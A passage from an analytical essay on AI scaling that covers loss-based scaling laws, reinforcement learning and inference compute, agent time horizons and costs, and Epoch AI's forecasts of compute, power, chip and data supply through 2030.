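The exponent is therefore about 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the data. Halving the side of the cubes multiplies the number needed by eight in three dimensions and by about 10^12 in 40. Succi and colleagues put the dimension for modern chatbots at about 100, which would make the exponent 0.04. They conclude that any data with more than 40 dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1 and are therefore "doomed to unsustainability". Rough data would have an even smaller exponent. By analogy with turbulent fluids, they multiply the exponent by a roughness factor, which is a third in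 the simplest theory of turbulence.

This argument would give the steepness premise a theoretical basis, but it has two weaknesses. Succi and colleagues describe 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, which can't show that the exponent must be small. The formula also gives inconsistent values for the dimension d, about 53 from Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for parameters and about 12 from Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34. The difference comes mostly from whether the fit includes a floor, so the dimension would have to be measured independently before anyone could use it to predict how much computing progress will require.

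### Loss and capability

The main objection to all these calculations is that low loss is not the goal in itself. Coveney and Succi concede this by calling loss a "pseudo-metric". A slightly wrong guess about the next word often makes no difference, especially in reasoning that the model can revise later. They add that loss is an even weaker guide to newer models trained to reason before answering.

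The objection doesn't automatically favour optimists, since loss could also fall without any useful gain. But there is good reason to expect some small reductions to matter a great deal. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) reports a loss of 5.16 for the large version of GPT-2 and 4.36 for GPT-3. GPT-3's loss is only about 15% lower, yet from a few examples it could attempt many tasks that GPT-2 handled badly.

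This is partly because loss is an average over every token. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on arithmetic, and learning arithmetic reduces the average loss on those tokens from 2 to 0. The model gains a new ability, but its overall loss falls by only 0.0002.

Small differences also accumulate over long texts. With Chinchilla's gap of 0.247, the model gives a real 100-token passage a probability about 5 × 10^10 times lower than a perfect predictor would. Halving the gap reduces that factor to about 230,000.

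Gundlach and colleagues convert loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic subjects. As loss falls, scores barely change at first, then rise quickly and finally level off in an S-shaped curve. The same reduction in loss can therefore bring a large gain or almost none, depending on where a model is on the curve. Tasks with several steps follow a different pattern because errors compound. If a task needs five correct answers in a row, a system that gets each one right 80% of the time completes the task 33% of the time. Raising its accuracy on each answer to 99% raises its completion rate to 95%.

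A score that stops rising is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) argues that an apparent limit is specific to a particular task, resource and range of budgets. The cause may be a temporary shortage of data, training that ended too soon, a design that can't represent the task, or a true limit, and these can look alike over a short range. Depending on the cause, longer training or a different design might restore the trend. Evidence for a true limit would require several well-chosen designs to level off at the same value over a long range. *Coupled Scaling* also conjectures, so far untested, that progress comes in steps, with new designs making abilities possible and further scaling then developing them.

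### A forecast about image recognition

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) gave an early warning about computing costs that is now old enough to check. It collected 1,058 research papers and compared the performance of their models with the computation the models used. Because the results came from many different research groups, the models differed in much more than size.

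In theory, the typical error of a statistical estimate falls no faster than the inverse square root of the amount of data, so doubling performance, meaning halving the error, takes at least four times the data. In the very flexible networks the researchers considered, the number of parameters has to grow along with the data. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows at least 16-fold with each doubling of performance, or at least as the fourth power. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, they found roughly the ninth power, with a plausible range from 7 to 13.9. A second measure, based on the hardware used for training, gave a power of about 14.

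The best models of the time mislabelled 11.5% of the photographs after about 10^23 FLOP of training. Thompson and colleagues extrapolated two curves that fitted the data about equally well:

| Error rate | Polynomial curve (FLOP) | Exponential curve (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (starting point) | 10^23 | 10^23 |
| 5% | 10^28 | 10^36 |
| 1% | 10^37 | 10^129 |

"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" estimates that reaching 5% error on ImageNet would cost about $100 billion, even on its polynomial curve. It considers that spending unlikely and argues that progress will require much more efficient methods. At 1% error, its polynomial and exponential estimates differ by 92 powers of ten, so such data are a poor guide to distant targets.

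In 2022 Google's CoCa model reached an error rate of 9.0%. The polynomial curve based on hardware put the compute needed for this at about 30 times the starting level, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Google trained CoCa on 2,048 of its own AI chips for about five days, or roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips ran at full speed. The forecast was about ten times too high, although its starting point is rounded to the nearest power of ten. Better methods could account for an error of that size, since Thompson and colleagues had estimated that three years of such improvements were worth a tenfold increase in compute.

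The 5% and 1% targets turned out to be a poor test of machine vision. A controlled experiment on image models, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, gave an error of 0.09 + 0.26/(C + 0.01)^0.35, where C is compute. Under that formula the error never falls below 9%, so no amount of compute would bring those models to 5%. Wrong labels on the photographs are probably a large part of the reason. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's test set are wrong. If so, a system that named every object correctly would score an error of at least 6%, and could do better only by reproducing the labellers' mistakes.

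The forecast for translation has a similar problem. Thompson and colleagues estimated that reducing the "error rate" for English to French from 54.4% to 10% would take at least 10^52 FLOP. The usual score for that test measures how closely a translation's words match those of a human reference. A second professional translator would also miss the 10% target, because a sentence has many good translations. In both cases, the extrapolated compute became astronomical near the top of an imperfect scale, which is not evidence that better vision or translation requires that much.

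### Shrinking gains from further scale

Five years after that forecast, Gundlach, Neil Thompson and a third colleague asked what diminishing returns mean for competition between developers. They compared a leading developer, whose training spending grows 3.6-fold each year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. For both, chips improve so that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, and better methods make each unit of computation 2.8 times as effective each year. They used a simplified version of the Chinchilla formula, L = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155, where L is the model's loss and C is effective training compute.

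Both developers start with 10^20 FLOP and a loss of 2.55. The leader's advantage in loss grows for a little over three years, peaks at about 0.20 and then shrinks. After ten years the leader spends about $340 million on a training run, 340,000 times as much as the meek developer. Its loss is then 1.71 and the meek developer's is 1.80, an advantage of 0.09. With the lower exponent from Kaplan and colleagues, the advantage peaks after about ten years but still shrinks afterwards.

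Records of actual models only partly support this. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap commercial models had been catching up with the best models on a harder version of MMLU, but the gap between models of a fixed size and the best models seemed to be constant or growing. They call the data inconclusive.

If the model is right, it supports the critics on one point, since a developer who only builds bigger imitators of human text will eventually spend enormous sums on improvements that are hard to detect. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that an ideal observer needs about 27 tokens to tell with 95% confidence which of two models is better if their losses differ by 0.1, and about 2,700 if they differ by 0.001.

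But the leader's advantage shrinks because both developers approach the same floor, the meek one on $1,000 a run. On this account, a developer can imitate human text cheaply long before the imitation is perfect. Gundlach and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that learn from a fixed body of text. They are unsure whether it holds for systems that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. Such systems can acquire skills that no human text contains. The conclusion may also fail in competition, where a slight edge can decide who wins.

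## Experiments with reinforcement learning and inference compute

Gundlach and colleagues left out reinforcement learning (RL), which takes a growing share of developers' computation. In RL, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers also use more inference compute for longer reasoning and repeated attempts.

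Loss on human text doesn't measure the benefit of reinforcement learning or inference compute, so researchers plot test scores or game ratings against the logarithm of compute. A straight line on such a plot means every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

### Hex and perfect play

Programs can play the board game Hex perfectly on small boards, which allows a test that isn't possible with language. Two players take turns placing tokens, and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns only from games against itself and a search through possible moves improves its choices. Jones varied network size and training length, then had 2,800 saved versions play one another. A conventional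 program that plays perfectly on these boards set the top of the rating scale.

Once a model had enough training to beat random play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, and Jones found no slowdown until play was perfect. The largest runs used about 10^17 FLOP. Perfect play is at least as good as the best human play, so the trend reached or passed the level of the best human players. Jones didn't test people, though, so we can't tell how much of the trend lies above that level.

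A gain of 500 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by about 18, so skill measured in odds grows slightly faster than the compute spent on it. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Jones notes that the same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won.

The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step in board size, and the 9 × 9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. If that rate held, perfect play on a 19 × 19 board would take the same card nearly 100,000 years. As in chess, this rapid growth applies to perfect play, and programs overtook people on large Hex boards in 2020 without playing perfectly.

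Jones also found that on the 9 × 9 board, ten times more training could make up for about 15 times less search during play, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar scaling with compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

Most tasks have no opponent that improves at the same pace as the learner. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore studied two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax, in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). They turned scores into Elo ratings by comparing agents on the same levels and counting the higher score as a win. In runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, using ten times as much compute added 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax.

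They then trained agents with 10^19 FLOP, a hundred times beyond the fitted range. Both agents ended about 80 points below the prediction. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in compute added only about 100 points to the best rating, less than half the fitted rate. Gains from compute could be starting to slow, although they tried only one model size at the largest budget and another might have done better. The run still reached 54.0% of the maximum score, against a previous published best of 20.6%, after 135 billion frames instead of 4 billion.

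In Craftax, a smaller model beat a larger one at 3 × 10^14 FLOP, although the larger model was ahead at both 10^14 and 10^15. Zheng and colleagues suspect that agents stopped practising combat once they learned to enter a dungeon, so a model could improve by replacing one skill with another, without needing the capacity for both. They doubt that one scaling law covers every RL environment.

### Where the curves for language models bend

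For language models, the largest published study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on experiments, mostly with mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The measure was the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

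R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how quickly the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

With their best recipe, a model with 8 billion parameters had a ceiling of 61%. In shorter runs with this recipe, B was about 2. At that value, compute of three times C_mid gives 90% of the possible gain and ten times gives 99%, so further compute adds almost nothing. Extending a straight line from the middle of the curve would wrongly predict continued gains.

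But the ceiling changed when Khatri and colleagues changed the model or the method. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Longer reasoning raised it too, although training was slower at first. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the RL compute.

Pre-training on text also affects how capable a model is when RL begins. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with budgets from 6.5 × 10^16 to 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, then taught them to solve puzzles from worked examples. Among models of the same size, those with more pre-training did better on the puzzles before any RL. A developer whose model has stopped improving with RL can therefore build a better one with more pre-training, though the gains from pre-training grow slowly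 with compute.

The newest evidence on whether RL gains flatten as compute grows is mixed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to two RL runs of the same 14-billion-parameter model. Both curves fitted the early data almost equally well. When the runs were continued to nearly twice the compute, the one trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code flattened out. The paper also cites Meta's report of straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model, but those gains were on the problems used in training. A straight-line trend over a twofold or even tenfold increase in compute is weak evidence that the trend will continue over the next thousandfold increase.

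Researchers also dispute whether RL gives a language model new abilities or only makes it more likely to use those it has. They investigate this by giving the model many attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − r)^N. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a thousand attempts.

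Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning (RL) often raised a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt but lowered its chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. The trained model had become better at the approaches it used most and had dropped rare ones that sometimes worked. On a planning task called BoxNet, RL raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. About one in eight of the trained model's responses used an approach absent from the original model's 16 responses to the same question. Sixteen responses are too few to show that the approach was new, and Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses its existing approaches can be enough to widen the range of problems it solves.

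RL can teach a system abilities it lacked at the start. AlphaZero, for example, starts from random play and learns to play Hex perfectly. But the comparatively short RL runs that researchers have published for language models may only reweight what the pre-trained model can already do, which would limit their gains to things the model already does occasionally.

### Ord's estimate of the price of RL

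In October 2025, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimated how much RL compute improves the leading models. OpenAI had published two charts showing how o1, its first reasoning model, scored on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a 100-fold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% through RL would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. A later chart for o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

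Ord attributes this to how little information RL provides. A model learning to predict text gets a correction at every token, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. He estimates that RL supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as text prediction.

The early gains were still cheap because developers started with so little RL. If RL costs 1% as much as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total training bill by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, the next tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord thought the leading developers were close to spending as much on RL as on pre-training in late 2025.

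He then compares RL with the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-4, treating each step as a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute. Citing Jones and the research group Epoch AI, he takes a 100-fold increase in training to bring the same gain as about 1,000 times more inference. Since RL needs twice as many powers of ten as inference, the same gain would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. He calculates that such an increase for Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, would mean replacing every chip with five data centres as large as the original and running them on five years of the world's electricity.

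The millionfold figure is less certain than the 10,000-fold one. Jones found that 10 times more training is worth 15 times more search, so 100 times more training is worth 225 times more search, not 1,000. With 225, Ord's method gives about 50,000-fold instead of a millionfold. If supply grows fivefold a year, it would take 6.7 years to rise 50,000-fold and 8.6 years to rise a millionfold. Both increases would be slow, but possible if growth continues.

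In Hex, AlphaZero's training was all RL, and ten times more of it improved play as much as 15 times more search. In OpenAI's charts, ten times more RL helped only as much as about three times more inference. This weaker effect therefore can't be a property of RL in general. It may come from the sparse scoring Ord describes, language models' large head start, or methods that were still immature.

His data are also limited. OpenAI removed the compute figures from the o1 charts, the training curves cover one kind of test from one company, and he has only indirect evidence about other developers. His calculation assumes the method stays the same, but Khatri and colleagues found large differences between methods in how quickly performance improves and how high it can go. Developers have a strong reason to look for a more efficient method before paying for a millionfold increase in compute for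 an inefficient one.

If Ord is right about current methods, developers will have to rely more on longer reasoning, which requires extra compute for every answer. Ord also argues that longer reasoning gives a model more time without making it more intelligent. This distinction matters less to someone who cares only about results, as long as more time keeps improving them.

### The half-life of an agent

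More time helps on a long task only if mistakes don't ruin the work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. It calls this length the agent's 50% time horizon.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer: an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, where a task's length is the time a person would need to do it. The agent's chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the half-life, equal to the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that must succeed 80% of the time can handle tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and one that must succeed 99% of the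 time can handle tasks about a seventieth as long. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured time horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is about a quarter instead of the predicted third, which Ord considers close enough given the noise.

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes a ten-hour task once in 2^10, or 1,024, attempts on average. If nobody can detect a mistake until the end, one success takes an average of 10,240 hours of work. But if somebody can check each hour's work and have the agent redo it when it is wrong, each hour takes two tries on average, and the whole task takes an average of 20 hours.

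| Length of task | Check only at the end | Check hourly, restart from the beginning | Check hourly, redo the failed hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 160 hours | 62 hours | 10 hours |
| 10 hours | 10,240 hours | 2,046 hours | 20 hours |
| 20 hours | 21 million hours | 2.1 million hours | 40 hours |

An agent that notices its mistakes early saves some work, but the compute it needs still grows exponentially with the length of the task unless it can also keep the part it got right. If it can, the compute grows only in proportion to the task's length. How the agent's work is organised can therefore change how fast compute grows, even if its error rate stays the same.

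The table assumes free and perfect checks. If a check misses one bad hour in ten, about 91% of the hours that pass are sound, and the ten-hour task succeeds 39% of the time. The compute needed again grows exponentially with task length, but with a half-life of about seven hours instead of one. Better checking therefore has the same effect as a better agent. The critics' case is strongest for work where mistakes can stay hidden for a long time, such as a scientific theory or a business strategy.

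### Is the failure rate constant?

Ord noticed from the start that people didn't fit his model. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of around twelve hours. With a constant failure rate, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at six hours and 0.4% at twelve.

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* withdrew the constant failure rate for AI agents too. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success is 2^(−(t/h)^k). The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, at about 0.6 for most agents, and were about 0.37 for people.

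METR itself uses a third curve, in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6, which makes that factor 1.8. The formulas agree at the 50% horizon but differ enormously far beyond it:

| Task length, in 50% horizons | Constant rate | Weibull, agents | METR's curve, agents | Weibull, people |
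|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2.9 | 1 in 2.8 | 1 in 2.4 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 5 |
| 100 | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 45 |

On METR's curve, the number of unaided attempts needed for one success grows roughly as the length of the task to the power 0.87, which is slightly slower than linear. On the Weibull curve, it eventually grows faster than any polynomial. METR's curve fits the data slightly better, but Ord leans towards the Weibull as more plausible before seeing the data. There are too few tasks far beyond an agent's horizon to show which curve is right, so the bottom row of the table is extrapolation.

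A falling failure rate could also come from averaging across tasks. If half the tasks are easy, with a low constant failure rate, and half are hard, with a high one, the agents that have not yet failed will increasingly be those working on easy tasks. The average failure rate then falls with time even though the rate for each task is constant. Ord raised this possibility in his original paper. If this is the explanation, an agent's chance of success on a particular hard task still falls exponentially.

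The new fits imply shorter horizons at high success rates. With k at 0.6, an agent that must succeed 99% of the time can handle only tasks about a thousandth as long as its 50% horizon, instead of a seventieth. Ord reports that this 99% horizon is about 20 times longer on METR's curve than on the Weibull, and he calls such figures deeply uncertain.

### Agents' costs and human wages

A long time horizon has little economic value if reaching it costs more than hiring a person. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) estimated agents' hourly cost from a METR chart of performance against spending. Ord divided the cost of a run by the time a person would need for the longest task the agent could complete in half its attempts at that level of spending. On the same chart, a human software engineer cost about $120 an hour.

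At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, but costs rose steeply as the agents approached their limits. Grok 4's cost rose from $0.40 to $13 an hour, and o3's reached $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, half of which it failed. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The cost of one attempt therefore rose 25-fold, from about $10 to $240, while the cost of a person paid by the hour would have risen less than threefold.

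Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and he infers that practical use will fall further and further behind METR's headline trend. But the chart covered only a few models, and he suspects METR's provisional prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high. He also didn't plot cost against release date, which he would need to do to show a change over time.

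The first system to complete a task rarely remains the cheapest for long. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly, so a cost above human wages may be a temporary obstacle. The comparison with wages also doesn't apply to superintelligence itself, which would do work that no person can do. A company or government might pay far more than $350 an hour for that work.

Splitting the work can lower the cost even without cheaper models. If GPT-5 did two hours of work in 45-minute pieces, with an average of two tries at each piece, the total would be about $52. Doing the work in a single two-hour run would cost about $480 per success, because half of the runs fail. The saving depends on the pieces fitting together and on each piece costing little to check. Programmers can often arrange both by writing automatic tests for each part of a program, but a mathematician with half of a proof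 may not know whether it is useful until the other half is finished.

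## How fast the supply of computing can grow

Developers can keep lengthening reasoning, adding reinforcement learning and enlarging models only while the supply of computation keeps growing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts updated in November 2026, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. The physical limits of computation are still far away, so over the next ten or fifteen years feasible supply means what the economy can build and pay for.

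### Where the growth comes from

Most of the fivefold annual growth has come from spending more. The cost of a leading training run has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold a year. The cost rose more slowly over a longer period. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found an increase of 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 3.1. By 2024 the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, about half of it for the chips.

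The extra money bought more chips, faster chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a leading training run has grown 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. Multiplied together, these imply that the computing used per run grew about 3.6-fold a year. That is a little below the 4.2-fold growth Epoch measured directly for the same period, because its records lack some of these figures for many models.

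The length of runs can't keep growing at that rate. Three such increases would turn a 100-day run into one of almost a year, and a developer who trains for much longer than that risks losing to a rival who starts later with better methods. Epoch AI warns that an end to this trend could slow overall growth after 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, the 4.2-fold growth would fall to about 2.7-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

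The fivefold rate is well documented only up to early 2025, because Epoch AI has had limited data on closed frontier models since then. No public estimate of training compute has appeared for the closed frontier models of 2026. In mid-2026, the largest training run that Epoch knew of was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Data centres and chip sales are better evidence for 2026.

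### Clusters and chips in 2026

Epoch measures a data centre's size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match the combined speed of the centre's chips. The table shows some of the sites that have been the largest, and two that may be the largest next.

| Date | Largest data centre | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
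| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million |
| October 2027 (planned) | Google, Goodnight | 2.0 million |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta, Hyperion | 3.7 million |

The record grew about 3.7-fold a year from the first row to Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) runs in Memphis. From there to Hyperion it would grow only about 2.2-fold a year. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected nothing much larger than Colossus 2 to open before the second half of 2027. A year's pause is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, because a few very large sites set the record and their opening dates often slip.

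Colossus 2 could support a much larger training run than any on record. At a fifth of its peak 8-bit speed, the utilization Dan Fu gave for leading training runs, it would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, ten times as much as the Grok 4 run. It isn't public whether anyone has used it for such a run, and a data centre doesn't necessarily work as a single training cluster.

Chip sales show how fast the whole industry is growing. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. This was close to the projection in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which had the total growing 2.25-fold a year to 100 million by December 2027. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in Google's own AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

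The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Training runs can grow fivefold a year while new capacity grows 2.5-fold only by lasting longer or taking a rising share of the world's chips, and neither can continue for long.

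### The forecast for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The forecast covered what suppliers could provide, not whether anyone would pay for it.

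| Limit | Largest run it allows by 2030 (FLOP) | Factors of ten above Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 1.3 to 2.8 |
| Power across linked sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| Chips and memory | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 2.3 to 4.0 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 2.1 to 5.6 |
| Delays inside clusters | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 3.8 to 5.3 |

In the first years, training runs grew faster than forecast. The largest known run used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024. The forecast fourfold growth would have brought that to 2 × 10^26 in 2025, but Grok 4 used more than twice that amount. The forecast for 2026 is about 8 × 10^26. Colossus 2 has several times the capacity needed for a run that large, but nobody outside the companies can check whether one took place.

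Epoch AI revisited the question in *AI in 2030* and still judged that growth would probably continue through the decade. It named a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### Electricity

Epoch expected electricity to run short first. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 model, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, lower precision to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power required by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

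Later estimates are similar or higher. A joint paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, estimates that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months. If that continued, the leading system of June 2030 would use 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. The largest sites of late 2026 are approaching one gigawatt.

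Even 16 gigawatts would be little more than 1% of American generating capacity, so the difficulty is getting enough power to the right place in time. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years. But according to Epoch AI's 2024 figures, transformers could take two years to arrive, a new power station waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and a new transmission line took about ten years, so a line needed by 2030 would need to be under way already.

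Building a power plant beside the data centre avoids part of the wait. The power is also affordable, since Epoch expected it to cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. Electricity is therefore more likely to delay growth around 2030 than to stop it, at least up to about 100 gigawatts. Epoch thought that going beyond that would take an unprecedented construction effort.

### Chips and memory

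An AI chip needs stacks of fast memory beside its processor, and factories join the two in a step called advanced packaging. In 2024, memory and packaging limited output more than processors did. Nvidia's H100 chips were on course to use only about 5% of the capacity that TSMC, their Taiwanese manufacturer, had for that generation of processors. TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, while memory makers had already sold most of their output for that period.

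Based on such plans, Epoch projected that annual production of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year. Chips are also becoming about 44% faster each year, so new computing capacity would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. The recent 2.5-fold growth is in the upper half of that range, so the factories have kept up with the forecast.

The supply of computing hasn't kept up with demand. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reported that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year. It also found that demand for the output of AI models seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Developers who devote more chips to training have fewer left to serve paying users.

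By taking a larger share of the world's chips, the leading developers can still expand their computing faster than the total stock grows. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing had been growing about fourfold a year. If both companies keep that pace while the world's stock grows threefold a year, they will use about 80% of it within five years. If the stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, a combined share that started at 20% will reach 100% by about mid-2029, and their computing could then grow only as fast as the stock.

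A company could make a single training run somewhat larger without adding chips. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that the three companies it examined, including OpenAI, used most of their research computing for other work, such as experiments. Moving chips from experiments to the final run would allow a one-time increase in its size but would slow research into better methods.

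### Data and delays

The supply of human text could run out at about the same time. Epoch estimated that the public web holds about 500 trillion tokens, while the largest known training sets of 2024 held about 15 trillion. According to the Chinchilla results, a model trained on all 500 trillion tokens should have about 25 trillion parameters, or one for every 20 tokens. Training it would take 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach this amount in 2028.

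Images and video might triple the stock of data, which would allow training runs about ten times larger. This assumes that a token of video is as useful for training as a token of text, and Epoch doubts that it is for reasoning.

Developers can also generate text with the models they already have. Epoch roughly calculates that a model using ten times more computation to reason step by step gives answers about as good as those of a model with ten times more training. Its output could then train that larger model. Producing the text would take about as much computation as training on it, so the total would double. At the recent rate of growth, a doubling takes only five months, so the shortage of text would be a minor problem.

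However, when Epoch wrote this, nobody had shown that the method worked for the main training of a leading model. It is most promising in mathematics and programming, where a program can reject wrong answers. In other fields, models trained on text from other models may repeat and amplify those models' errors. Data is therefore the least certain of the limits, with estimates that span more than a factor of 1,000.

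Delays inside clusters limit how fast a model can be trained, and more chips can't remove that limit. A model adjusts its parameters after each batch of training text, so the batches have to run in sequence. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size the reduction is small. Within each step, signals have to pass through the layers in order, and chips that share a layer have to exchange results before the next layer can start. Larger models have more layers, so each step takes longer.

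Data centres that are far apart can still be used together for very large training runs. Suppose 11,000 kilometres of glass fibre links data centres across the United States in a loop. Two trips around the loop take 110 milliseconds, which allows about 240 million adjustments to the model in 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the model could process more than 10^16 tokens, enough for a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

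The time spent waiting between layers sets the tighter limit, which Epoch estimated at 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP per training run. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, runs would reach that range between late 2030 and early 2033. Efficiency could fall sooner, because on existing hardware moving data takes longer than calculating once runs are large enough. Longterm Wiki, summarising another Epoch paper, puts that threshold at 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which runs would reach in late 2027 on the same trend. With faster connections and larger batches, runs would reach both limits later.

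### Money and world output

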